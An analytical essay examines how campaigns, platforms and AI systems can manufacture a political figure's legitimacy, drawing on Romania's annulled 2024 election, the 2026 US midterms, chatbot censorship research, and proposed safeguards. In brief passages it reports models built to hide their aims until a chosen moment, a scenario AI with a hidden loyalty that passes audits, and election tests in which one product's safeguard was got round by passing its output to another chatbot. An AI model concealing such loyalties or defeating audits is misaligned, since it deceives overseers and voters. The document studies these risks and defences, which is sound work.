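Some influencers have confirmed that they took money, and TikTok told the Romanian authorities that it had seen "coordinated volunteers". The scale is less certain. Romanian intelligence counted nearly 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, TikTok said it had removed a network of 78 accounts with 1,781 followers. TikTok later reported 27,199 fake accounts, but these mainly promoted AUR and supported Georgescu "to a lesser extent". The counts may differ partly because real volunteers who follow instructions are coordinated, but their accounts aren't fake.

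In October 2026 prosecutors charged Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman, with corrupting voters. They accuse him of sending 868 TikTok gifts worth $251,065 to 105 users, and $39,160 in cryptocurrency to two people (Pușcaș, 2026, *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters*). Viewers buy these virtual gifts for live streamers, who can turn them into money. Prosecutors say Peșchir paid influencers and rewarded voters who declared their support, until users came to expect gifts for backing Georgescu. Romanian intelligence put his spending higher, at $381,000 or more, and *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026) describes a case file that mentions about €1 million.

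Peșchir said in his defence that he enjoys tipping influencers with his own money and happens to be a fan of Georgescu, according to the cryptocurrency news site ChainCatcher. He said this before prosecutors charged him, and he has not yet stood trial.

Georgescu denies using troll farms and credits volunteers for his popularity. Transcripts from the case suggest some contact between him and Peșchir. *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Pricop, 2026) reports that Peșchir approached a campaign volunteer to offer his services, and that a message from the candidate's account later advised him to delete their conversation. This doesn't establish who wrote the message or whether Georgescu knew about the payments.

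Some of the money for promoting Georgescu allegedly came from a rival, the National Liberal Party, which had paid for an online campaign to help its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă. Somebody allegedly turned that campaign into promotion for Georgescu. A communications agency, Kensington Communication, complained to prosecutors in 2024. Prosecutors were still working on the case in December 2026, according to *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* (Neag, 2026).

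Romanian officials suggested that a foreign state was responsible, and many people assumed they meant Russia. VIGINUM concluded in February 2025 that the sponsor was unknown. It investigated an agency that had offered influencers €1,000 for a video, and found that the agency had links to companies that market online casinos, one of them Ukrainian. Commercial middlemen can work for anyone, so these links don't show whether Russia was involved. The European Commission is still investigating TikTok's role. *Documente secrete despre alegerile anulate din România, trimise la Bruxelles* (Draghici, 2026) reports that the Commission expects to reach conclusions by the end of 2026.

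After two years, nobody has publicly proved that a controller chose Georgescu, and there may not have been one. A rich admirer, a diverted advertising campaign, real enthusiasts and fake accounts could all have promoted him without a common plan.

### The annulled election and the rerun

Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December. Two days later the president declassified the intelligence files, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court unanimously annulled the whole election. Polls differed on who would have won the run-off. Georgescu had already gained public support by appearing capable, but the annulment stopped him before he could reach office.

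The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu v. Romania* summarises the judges' reasons. Platform algorithms had promoted one candidate aggressively, his material lacked the labels that election law requires, and the intelligence files contradicted his claim to have spent nothing. The judges also objected to his "non-transparent and manipulatory use" of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, but the summary does not describe any specific use of AI.

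There is little public evidence that generative AI mattered in the operation to promote Georgescu. VIGINUM describes volunteers, fake accounts and paid influencers, but no AI-written propaganda or chatbots. TikTok's recommendation algorithm is a form of AI, but it belongs to TikTok and ranks every candidate's videos. Romanian authorities say the algorithm favoured Georgescu because TikTok failed to label his videos as political, which TikTok says is false. The case is therefore useful evidence of how people can exploit a ranking system they do not own, but it provides little evidence of how well AI can persuade people.

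The legal argument over the annulment continues. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected his case because the right he relied on covers only elections to a legislature. The court said in its *Q&A* (2025) that it had not judged the fairness of the election or the annulment. In November 2026 AUR published a report of more than 400 pages attacking the annulment, and the presidency replied that the report brought "no new arguments", according to Rachieru (2026) in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment of the 2024 elections*. President Nicușor Dan also said that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment, according to Nitu (2026) in *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*.

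Electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, the leader of AUR, replaced him as the main nationalist candidate and won the first round with about 41%, then lost the run-off to Dan, 46.4% to 53.6%. Coordinated promotion continued. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* describes TikTok accounts that its monitors found impersonating candidates or parties in the five weeks before the vote. BFMI and Sensika (2025) found similar promotion in Bulgaria and Kosovo.

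### Did TikTok win him the votes?

VIGINUM says a candidate's online visibility is not enough to explain why people voted for him. VSquare, an investigative news site, points out that neither the Constitutional Court nor the intelligence files address how the operation affected the algorithm or the voting.

The known sums look far too small to explain Georgescu's support through ordinary campaign spending. Chen, Kalla and Le estimated a cost of $100 per persuaded voter for American campaigns. Even at a tenth of that cost, €1 million would have won only about 100,000 of his 2.12 million votes. Either the algorithm greatly multiplied the effect of the money, or most of his voters had other reasons for supporting him.

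The speed of Georgescu's rise is also hard to attribute to TikTok alone. If half of voters used the platform, it would have had to persuade about a quarter of them within days to produce the 12-point gap between the last poll and the result. Most estimates of slanted media's persuasion rate are well below that. Some of the gap was probably polling error, since Georgescu did especially well among Romanians living abroad, whom pollsters find hard to reach.

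The promotion could have put Georgescu in the run-off by supplying just a sixth of his votes, since he finished about 351,000 ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. That is much more plausible than the promotion winning him all his votes. There were more than a dozen candidates, many voters were tired of the established parties, and campaign experiments suggest that persuasion works better when voters cannot simply follow a party label.

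The TikTok campaign probably did more to direct existing discontent towards Georgescu than to create it. Georgescu and Simion won 36.8% between them in 2024, and Simion alone won more than that six months later, when the campaign was widely known. Anger at the annulment may have added to Simion's vote.

### What outsiders can measure

In real campaigns such as Romania's, investigators can often establish that somebody used a method, because payments, deleted accounts and internal messages leave records. They can usually estimate reach as well, but view counts make these estimates look more reliable than they are. Georgescu's hashtag got 73.2 million views, nearly four for every person in the country, but one person can watch many videos, and fake accounts can add views.

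The effect of a campaign on a national platform is much harder to establish, because the campaign leaves hardly any unexposed group for comparison. Researchers could compare places with more and fewer TikTok users, as Fujiwara and colleagues did with Twitter, but they would still have to separate TikTok's effect from those of age, income and emigration. They also need data that platforms hold. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) uses the Romanian election as a case study in the dispute over researchers' access to such data under European law.

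Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter is a rare case in which researchers tested for an effect, by linking people's survey answers to what they had seen. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and that the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the operation may also have aimed to spread distrust, so the result does not prove that it failed completely.

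### The American midterms of 2026

AI played a clearer part in a Russia-linked attack on James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused him of misconduct. It drew more than 850,000 views in a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a group that had made a similar false accusation against the Democratic vice-presidential candidate, Tim Walz, in 2024.

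The next morning, when testers asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim. AI Overview, the summary at the top of Google's search results, also repeated the claim, linking to pages that did not mention it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* attributes this to a "data void", a period when a false claim is online but no reliable source has discussed it yet. The group may not have been targeting chatbots. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms the month before.

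A chatbot's mistake is especially harmful here because few people would ask such a question about Talarico unless they had already come across the accusation, and some would ask because they doubted it. The chatbot's answer then looked like independent confirmation, although it came from the same source as the accusation.

There is no evidence that the video changed any votes, and a rough calculation suggests that its direct effect was small. If its viewers were spread across the United States in proportion to population, about 77,000 lived in Texas. If the video changed 3% of their votes, that would be about 2,300 in a state where more than 11 million people voted in 2024. Nobody outside Google and Microsoft knows how many users received the false answers.

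Attacks of this sort can damage a rival, as Agent-5 does in Kastner's scenario, but they do not give anyone a reason to admire the chosen figure, which a controller also needs.

American campaigns have made AI footage themselves. In October 2025 the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns published an advertisement in which an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke a sentence about the government shutdown. Schumer had said it to a reporter, but not on camera. A fact-checker would have found the quotation accurate, but viewers were also reacting to an AI-generated face and tone of voice. This is closer to framing than to fabrication, and rules against false statements may not cover it.

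The number of operations that researchers find may be a poor guide to how many exist. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reports that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies weakened before the midterms. With fewer people exchanging warnings, more operations could go unnoticed.

### AI swarms and false agreement

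The Romanian campaign needed organisers, volunteers and paid influencers, any of whom could talk. An AI swarm would need far fewer people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define one as a set of AI agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
- adapt to the way people respond;
- need little human supervision;
- can operate on several platforms.

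Older networks of automated accounts repeated similar messages on similar schedules, which made them fairly easy to detect. Members of an AI swarm could have different habits, different opinions on football and a history of years of ordinary conversation. They could also join groups that distrust each other and gradually express the same view in each, so that the view would seem to have support from all sides.

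False agreement works because people reasonably learn from one another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a politician is competent. An ordinary acquaintance would praise a competent politician 60% of the time and an incompetent one 40% of the time. If ten independent acquaintances all praise the politician, the person should now be about 96% sure. If one operator runs all ten accounts and would have praised the politician regardless of competence, the person's estimate should stay at 30%.

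Suspicion undoes this effect, as it does with a run of staged crises. If the person thinks there is an even chance that one operator is behind all ten, their belief should barely move from 30%. People who knew swarms were common might stop learning from strangers online, which would protect them from false praise but also make them ignore real praise. Schroeder and colleagues expect some people to move to private groups or rely more on celebrities and established news organisations. A controller who has a famous figure or influence over a trusted newspaper could benefit from this shift.

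Swarms of fake accounts could affect legitimacy even though their praise is not consent in Beetham's sense. Schroeder and colleagues describe how swarms could do this indirectly, by spreading doubts about courts and electoral commissions until people tolerate a postponed election or the rejection of a certified result. That would weaken the rules constraining a political figure before anyone had to praise the figure.

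These are predictions, and Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on how platforms, media and governments behave. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network already seems to be using a related tactic. It copies articles across hundreds of websites that hardly anyone reads, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data.

### Mali and Ethiopia

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect operations that combine people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgement while AI translates, varies messages and keeps invented personalities consistent. They cite one state-backed campaign that published more articles after adopting AI, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less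 credible.

The two case studies, Mali and Ethiopia, are countries where armed conflict has divided people over who has the right to rule. In Mali, many domestic and foreign groups compete to shape opinion, and few news organisations are strong enough to filter what they say. Military officers took power there in coups in 2020 and 2021. Unelected rulers have more use for visible enthusiasm, but Mali's would have to compete with others who could also manufacture it. Ethiopia's government is better able to organise online support for its foreign policy and its account of events. It is therefore closer to the kind of controller that already holds office, and a swarm would add to its existing apparatus.

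Limited internet access makes the likely effect harder to judge. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most common source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. Most people would never encounter a swarm directly, but many journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders are online and pass on what they read. Villagers who heard a claim on the radio would be unable to see that it came from suspicious accounts, and an online correction might never reach them. Journalists and election observers could also mistake a false consensus among connected people for national opinion.

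### Who decides what a chatbot will say?

All these campaigns tried to influence systems that somebody else owned. Whoever controls an AI model, or can give orders to its developer, does not need to trick it. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that the methods developers use to keep models safe can also serve censorship and manipulation, and they distinguish three stages at which someone can intervene:

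| Stage | Difficulty | How deep the change goes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the text a model learns from | High | Fundamental, because the model never learns what is missing | Chinese companies filter out politically sensitive material |
| Training it to prefer some answers | Moderate | Lasting, though further training can undo it | China's regulator reportedly requires 5,000 to 10,000 test prompts that a model must refuse |
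| Adding hidden instructions or filters | Low | Superficial and easy to reverse | A changed instruction made Grok talk about South Africa |

Chinese rules from 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values". About half of the prompts on the refusal list concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Chatbots such as DeepSeek refuse to discuss the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square.

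In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined what such refusals protect by giving ten models requests that were identical except for one political feature. Chinese-developed models refused much more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country, so general caution cannot explain the difference. Whether a request would help people act together also affected refusals more than whether it favoured the government, and the models were more likely to refuse even requests to organise peaceful support for the government.

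This pattern fits the theory, found in Edmond's model of revolts, that regimes fear coordination more than criticism. Such refusals also have a drawback for a controller, since an assistant with these limits would not help a popular figure's supporters arrange a rally. The study cannot show that Chinese regulation caused the refusals, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data and design. The restrictions were not very secure either, since the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

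If a company builds these restrictions into a freely available model, everyone who runs a copy may inherit them, including people in countries with no such law. Training text can also carry a slant across borders. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text in that script has passed through censorship. Liu and colleagues review research that found state media in training data can make a model describe a country's leaders and institutions more favourably. A government could thus improve how foreign chatbots portray its leader without the cooperation of the companies that make them.

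Democracies have milder versions of the problem. Ball and Hackemann describe how the Trump administration pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Elon Musk, who owns the chatbot Grok, publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with, and its tone soon changed. In May 2025, Grok's replies to unrelated questions began to include claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann treat this as deliberate promotion of Musk's politics, while his company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. That November, Grok's replies described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk said people had manipulated it with their questions.

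Both episodes quickly became public and brought ridicule rather than admiration, but the claims were absurd and Grok made them on X, where anyone could read them. Most chatbot conversations are private. Liu and colleagues point out that only the user who receives a refusal sees it, whereas researchers can find and count deleted posts. An assistant that left out a leader's failures would be even harder to catch, since users seldom notice missing facts they didn't know to ask about. The experiments on chatbots with a slight political lean suggest that each user's opinions would change very little, but none tested a country in which every available assistant left out the same facts for years.

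## What happens when manipulation is exposed, and which safeguards help

A controller who has put a figure in office still needs the public to accept that person as the rightful ruler. High approval ratings don't prove that acceptance. Where the state punishes critics, some people may say they approve out of fear, and even people who sincerely like a ruler may not believe that person has the right to rule.

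### Is Putin's popularity sincere?

Pollsters can reduce respondents' fear by using a list experiment. They show a random half of respondents the names of three politicians, and the other half the same three names plus the leader's. Everyone reports how many they support, but not which. Nobody can tell whether a person who answers "two" supports the leader, but the difference between the two groups' average answers gives the share of people who support the leader.

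*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of this method in Russia in early 2015, in which people were asked how many politicians on a list they supported. In January, people who saw three names said they supported 1.11 politicians on average, and people who also saw Vladimir Putin's name said 1.92. The difference of 0.81 means that about 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they supported him, and the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The method doesn't protect everyone, because someone who supports none of the four has to answer "zero", which reveals that they don't support Putin.

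The gap was much larger when the researchers repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022. But Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?*, doubt that fear explains it. They also ran the experiment on people whom Russians have no obvious reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro, and found large gaps there too:

| Survey | Name added to the list | Support when asked directly | Support in the list experiment |
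|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Alexei Navalny | 22% | 23% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% to 48% |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev | 61% | 39% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which makes almost anyone look less popular in a list experiment than in a direct poll. In June 2021, the gap between the two measures was about the same for Putin as for Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982. A year later, after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin's gap was 7 points larger than Castro's with one kind of list and 2 points smaller with another. Fear seems an unlikely explanation for the gaps, because it would mean Russians were more nervous about discussing Castro than Navalny, an opposition leader whom the state had just jailed. Frye and colleagues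 think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, but the margins of error are wide enough that a fair number of people could have been afraid to answer truthfully.

Sincere approval can still rest on what state television chose to show. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) also raise the possibility that people support an authoritarian ruler partly because they think others do. If so, publishing high ratings would help produce that support.

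These surveys asked whether people supported Putin's activities, which doesn't measure legitimacy. The share who said they did fell from 86% in January 2015 to 63% in November 2020, while he stayed in office. He may have kept power because people still accepted his right to rule or because they were afraid, and we can't tell which from approval ratings.

### When losing voters accept the winner

In a democracy, acceptance of a government depends mainly on people who voted for somebody else. The political scientist Christopher Anderson and colleagues called their acceptance "losers' consent" in a 2005 book. In surveys in many countries, voters on the winning side report more satisfaction with democracy than those on the losing side. But a dissatisfied voter may still obey the new government and wait for the next election. Beetham treats consent as something people do, so the gap in satisfaction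 probably exaggerates how many losers reject the winner.

Schäfer and Wenker (2025) argue in *Losers’ dissent* that losing an election damages populist voters' view of democracy more than other voters', because populist voters treat the result as a sign of whether the system works at all. An experiment in Austria before the 2024 election found that a victory for the party people disliked most made them more willing to support undemocratic behaviour, mainly because they feared the winner would break democratic norms. *Angry losers*, by contrast, reports that making people feel an electoral loss had no effect on their anti-democratic attitudes. What people expect the winner to do may matter more than how bitter they feel about losing.

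Expectations also seem to have mattered in the 2026 American midterms. Associated Press' *Democrats' faith in election results is falling but exceeds Republicans'* (2026) reported that 55% of Democratic voters were confident the votes would be counted accurately, down from 75% in 2022. Most of them called President Trump's attempts to influence elections a major problem. ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted* (2026) reported that most Americans were not confident he would accept the results if Republicans lost. After the vote, States United Democracy Center's *Survey* found more confidence in elections than at any point since the 2024 presidential cycle. Fears about an election can apparently fade quickly once it is over, though the three polls asked different questions and some of the recovery may come from people whose side won.

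If a manufactured candidate won an apparently fair election, the controller would only have to avoid giving the losing side proof of manipulation, not win them over. Many of them would suspect a plot anyway. In American surveys around the elections of 2016, 2018 and 2020, people whose side had lost became more inclined to believe in conspiracies. Their suspicions are therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and the winner's supporters could easily dismiss them even when they were right.

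### When people learn that someone interfered

Tomz and Weeks (2020), in *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, studied how Americans react to proof of interference. In spring 2018 they asked 2,948 people to imagine the 2024 presidential election. Depending on the version, a foreign country stayed out, endorsed a candidate, threatened consequences if that candidate lost, or intervened by giving money, spreading information or hacking voting machines. The candidate it favoured always won.

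In *What Americans really think about foreign interference in U.S. elections* (2019), Tomz and Weeks report that only 5% of respondents disapproved of a foreign country's behaviour when it stayed out of the election. Disapproval was 75 percentage points higher when the country spread damaging but true information, 81 points higher when it spread lies and 85 points higher when it hacked voting machines. Because true information drew almost as much disapproval as lies, a foreign controller who relied on framing and avoided false statements would probably get little credit for that if the operation were exposed.

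The effect on trust depended on who had benefited. When endorsements or threats helped the Republican, Democrats' trust in the result and faith in American democracy fell by 22 to 45 points, but their trust hardly changed when the same acts helped the Democrat. Republicans reacted in much the same way. Direct action, such as hacking, reduced trust more, but people still reacted less strongly when their own candidate benefited.

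In those stories the candidate may have done nothing wrong. Tomz and Weeks's *(When) Would Voters Punish Candidates for Seeking Foreign Help* reports further experiments, run in 2023, in which a presidential candidate had asked a foreign country for help. Even when there was no doubt that the candidate had asked, 73% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans still preferred their own party's candidate.

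Swing voters and some voters from the candidate's own party did withdraw support, because they came to see the candidate as less ethical, less competent and further from their own views. Those losses could still decide an election. A candidate who leads by 51% to 49% loses if one supporter in twenty stays at home. But voters punished the candidate less when party leaders defended the request or when people disputed what had happened, and a controller with influence over the news could arrange both.

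Neither study covers a controller inside the country. Americans might mind a domestic company less than a foreign government, and they might forgive a front figure who did not know about the plot.

### Calling the evidence fake

A politician whose secret comes out can also dismiss the true evidence as fake. The benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured it in five experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal about an offensive remark by a former politician. Some then saw an invented statement in which the politician called the story false. In one version, the politician also said that nobody can know what is true these days, and in another, the politician blamed political opponents.

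Both versions of the false denial worked when people had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when there was no reply, compared with 32% to 34% after a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became a little more favourable to the politician. When people had watched a video, claiming that it was a deepfake failed in three of four tests.

Politicians accused of a scandal may gain little more by calling the story misinformation than by simply denying it. Plain denials did slightly worse, but the difference could be chance. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain from making it. The scandals were fairly minor and the politicians were no longer active, so someone accused of staging a deadly crisis might find it much harder to avoid blame this way.

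Schiff and colleagues finished these experiments in 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so video evidence may now be less effective against false denials. A case from Sudan suggests why. The politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that AI had produced a recording that investigators showed was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that most commenters rejected his excuse because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not imitate. They were right about the recording, but their reasoning becomes less reliable as AI improves.

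Much of the evidence against a controller would be written, such as payment records, internal messages and the settings of a ranking algorithm. In these experiments, politicians were most successful at dismissing written evidence. By contrast, viewers in Peru in 2000 could watch video of Montesinos handing over the bribe, and hardly anyone would have believed that the footage was computer-generated.

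### Propaganda that people see through

Some governments make little effort to hide their manipulation. Huang's *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* tested crude Chinese state messages in an April 2016 experiment with 598 internet users. One group read a state journalist's poem praising Xi Jinping, another read an editorial attacking a well-known critic, and a third read a report claiming that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed a television gala. A control group read no propaganda.

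People who saw the messages thought worse of the country and its government overall, and were more interested in moving abroad. They were also less willing to protest, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Huang's explanation is that a state able to force such material on everybody must be powerful, so resisting it looks dangerous. Propaganda of this sort produces obedience while it wears away legitimacy. (The gala report, which was the blandest, had no clear effect on opinions but still discouraged protest.)

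The deterrent may fail when a government changes course. Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, surveyed 3,314 people in China in December 2022, just after protests and the sudden end of the country's strict COVID-19 policy. Forceful slogans in favour of reopening made protests against a local lockdown seem more justified, since the central government now apparently agreed with the protesters, and did not make people less willing to protest. People who read milder messages citing medical experts, first for the old policy and then for the new one, rated the government's handling of the pandemic lower.

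A controller who builds a figure's reputation on competence would be vulnerable to that second problem. The more convincing the original story was, the harder it is to reverse. An AI assistant could make the contradiction less noticeable by not mentioning the old story, but that would only work on people who had forgotten it.

### Does exposure end a leader's legitimacy?

In the American experiments, exposing manipulation mostly divides opinion. The people who lose trust in the result are largely those who voted against the winner, and the winner cannot take their acceptance for granted. A leader elected with 52% of the vote could keep nearly all of those supporters and still lose the consent of the other 48%. Under Weber's definition, that leader would be legitimate to only about half of voters.

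Survey experiments don't measure how courts, legislators and officials respond to proof of manipulation. About half of Republicans still approved of Richard Nixon when he resigned over Watergate in August 1974, but his party's leaders in Congress had told him he would lose a vote to remove him. Fujimori's government fell within about ten weeks of the Montesinos film's broadcast. In Russia, where no institution could act against Putin, some people who were sure the state had bombed its own citizens voted for him anyway. Exposure may therefore bring down a leader even when the public is divided, if someone has the power to act and expects to survive doing so.

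Exposure is also more likely to work when it comes early. A warning can spoil a pretext before anyone uses it, as American officials tried to do before the invasion of Ukraine. Before a vote, wavering supporters can still leave, and a court can stop a candidate, as Romania's did, though this caused lasting anger. Once the candidate is in office, people with the same proof also have to overcome the police, patronage and the public's habit of obeying whoever governs.

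Exposure also depends on somebody finding the proof. Other safeguards are meant to stop the process earlier, but most give someone power over information, and a controller would want that power.

### More than one source, more than one AI

The best-supported safeguard is a source of information that the controller doesn't own. It blocks the first step, gaining control of what people learn. One independent TV channel reduced the vote for Russia's new pro-Putin party by about 9 percentage points in 1999, and the film that ruined Montesinos appeared on a small station he had not tried to buy. In the theory of competing senders, a rival needs access to the evidence, so open records and protection for people who leak secrets are part of this safeguard.

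Counting outlets can be misleading. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) recounts OpenAI's October 2026 report that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven invented journalists in news outlets around the world. The legitimate outlets that published some of these stories had separate owners but the same hidden supplier. Many newspapers and chatbots running on one company's model could be in a similar position.

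Competition between AI companies would limit how many votes any one of them could move. A generous estimate is that a covert slant in a popular assistant could move 0.6% of all votes. If three companies shared that assistant's users equally and only one slanted its answers, the estimate would fall to 0.2%. People who compared answers might also notice the slant. Competition wouldn't help if a government ordered all three companies to slant their answers the same way.

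Keeping the media market open also usually takes a regulator that can license broadcasters, fund public media or break up companies. That regulator could punish a critical owner in the name of diversity, much as Peru's government punished Baruch Ivcher.

### Labels, watermarks and records of origin

Labelling targets the second step, in which a figure comes to look capable. A visible label tells viewers that AI made an image. A watermark is a signal, which may be hidden, in the image itself. A provenance record is a signed history of where a file came from and how people edited it. These tools could help expose a fabricated event. They would be useless against a staged crisis, because a camera would attach a valid provenance record to real footage of power cuts that someone had secretly caused.

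Between February and August 2026, and again in October, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested how well AI products handle false election claims. Ahmed, one of the researchers, reports that all six chatbots in the first part of the study refused to endorse claims about rigged voting machines or mass voter fraud, even under pressure. They made some smaller mistakes, such as Claude wrongly stating that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

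But every image, audio and video tool the researchers tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. When the researchers asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. They failed again after California began requiring companies to attach provenance data to AI images and offer free detection tools.

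The good result may not extend to new lies, which a controller would probably prefer. The myth of rigged voting machines has been rebutted in print for years, but the accusation against James Talarico in Texas was only a day old when two leading chatbots repeated it.

The tests also show that one company's safeguards achieve little alone. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, the image generator Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then gave that picture to Google's Gemini, which changed the letters to ballots on request. Safeguards also changed within months. By October ChatGPT was answering such requests with cartoons, but Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

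Accurate labels would not solve everything. Chen and colleagues' chatbot was just as persuasive when it disclosed that it was an AI, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a warning of partisan bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. People seem to care more about which side a message favours than about what produced it, so a label naming the sponsor should help more than one disclosing the use of AI. Partial labelling can also backfire. In 2020 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings.

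Whoever issues the marks that certify content as trustworthy could refuse them to critics. A detailed record of a video's origin might identify the person who secretly filmed an official taking a bribe.

### What European law covers

The European Union has gone further than most governments in writing such safeguards into law. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. In principle, this blocks the third step, from appearance to support. The ban may be hard to apply to a slight slant, because each user's opinion shifts too little to give anyone an obvious injury to complain of. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security, a justification that a government would probably give.

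The Act also requires companies to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, and users to disclose deepfakes. It classes AI intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. These rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving companies with existing generators until February 2027 to add the marks, and postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the latest.

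A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Advertisements must state who paid for them, and sponsors from outside the EU may not buy any in the three months before a vote. The regulation would probably have covered the Romanian influencers who were paid to describe an "ideal candidate", but it doesn't cover unpaid volunteers or a platform owner who biases the algorithm. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising on their platforms in the EU, which may hurt unknown candidates more than incumbents, who get news coverage anyway.

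Laws against manipulation require someone to decide what counts as manipulation. Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods lets ministers order corrections, and its early targets included opposition politicians. In March 2022 Russia made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army, and prosecutors used it against people who described the war accurately. The European rules are narrower and allow appeals to independent courts, so the danger depends a good deal on whether those courts stay independent. Disclosure rules are also safer than rules about truth, because the power to demand a sponsor's name is more limited than the power to declare a statement false.

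### Rules for the most capable systems

Forethought proposes safeguards against the kind of AI in the scenarios, most of them aimed at the first step. Developers would write rules forbidding their systems to help with coups, and let several independent groups test whether the systems obey. Auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code for secret loyalties. Security would have to hold even against a company's own executives. Governments would promise not to use AI for partisan ends and buy military AI from several providers.

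Nobody has tested these measures against a system as capable as the ones they are meant for. Forethought accepts that a secret loyalty could be very hard to detect, especially if the developer is far ahead of its auditors. It cites experiments in which researchers built models that hid their aims until a chosen moment. Kastner's Agent-5 passes its rivals' tests for much the same reason. An audit that misses a hidden loyalty may make matters worse by certifying the system as neutral.

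Sharing AI capabilities is meant to stop one group from monopolizing superhuman strategy and persuasion. It could stop a CEO from getting better speeches than everyone else, but it would also give the same tools to more people who might want to take control. That tradeoff seems reasonable where rivals can answer each other, but it is worse where the same system can also help build weapons. Access might therefore have to cover some abilities and not others.

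The rules could become a means of control. A government with the power to inspect a model and dictate its behaviour could demand a flattering account of its leader, and some governments already press companies to change what their chatbots will say. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that a leader could not remove some of them alone, and that leaders might never consider seizing power unless they saw an easy opportunity.

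### Keeping the count out of one person's hands

In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026) that the Trump administration was itself repeating falsehoods about American elections. He said it had also cut back the help that federal agencies used to give local officials with election security. If Congress had earlier created a federal office to correct election falsehoods, that office might now report to an administration that repeats them.

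However, the Constitution leaves the running of American elections to the states, which share the work with thousands of local offices. This protects the fourth step, from support to office, because a president who dominated the news still wouldn't control the vote count. It doesn't help voters who have already been misled, and small offices are poorly equipped to deal with foreign hackers without help. Norden said that restoring the federal money would not be enough, because many election officials no longer trust the federal government and would refuse it.
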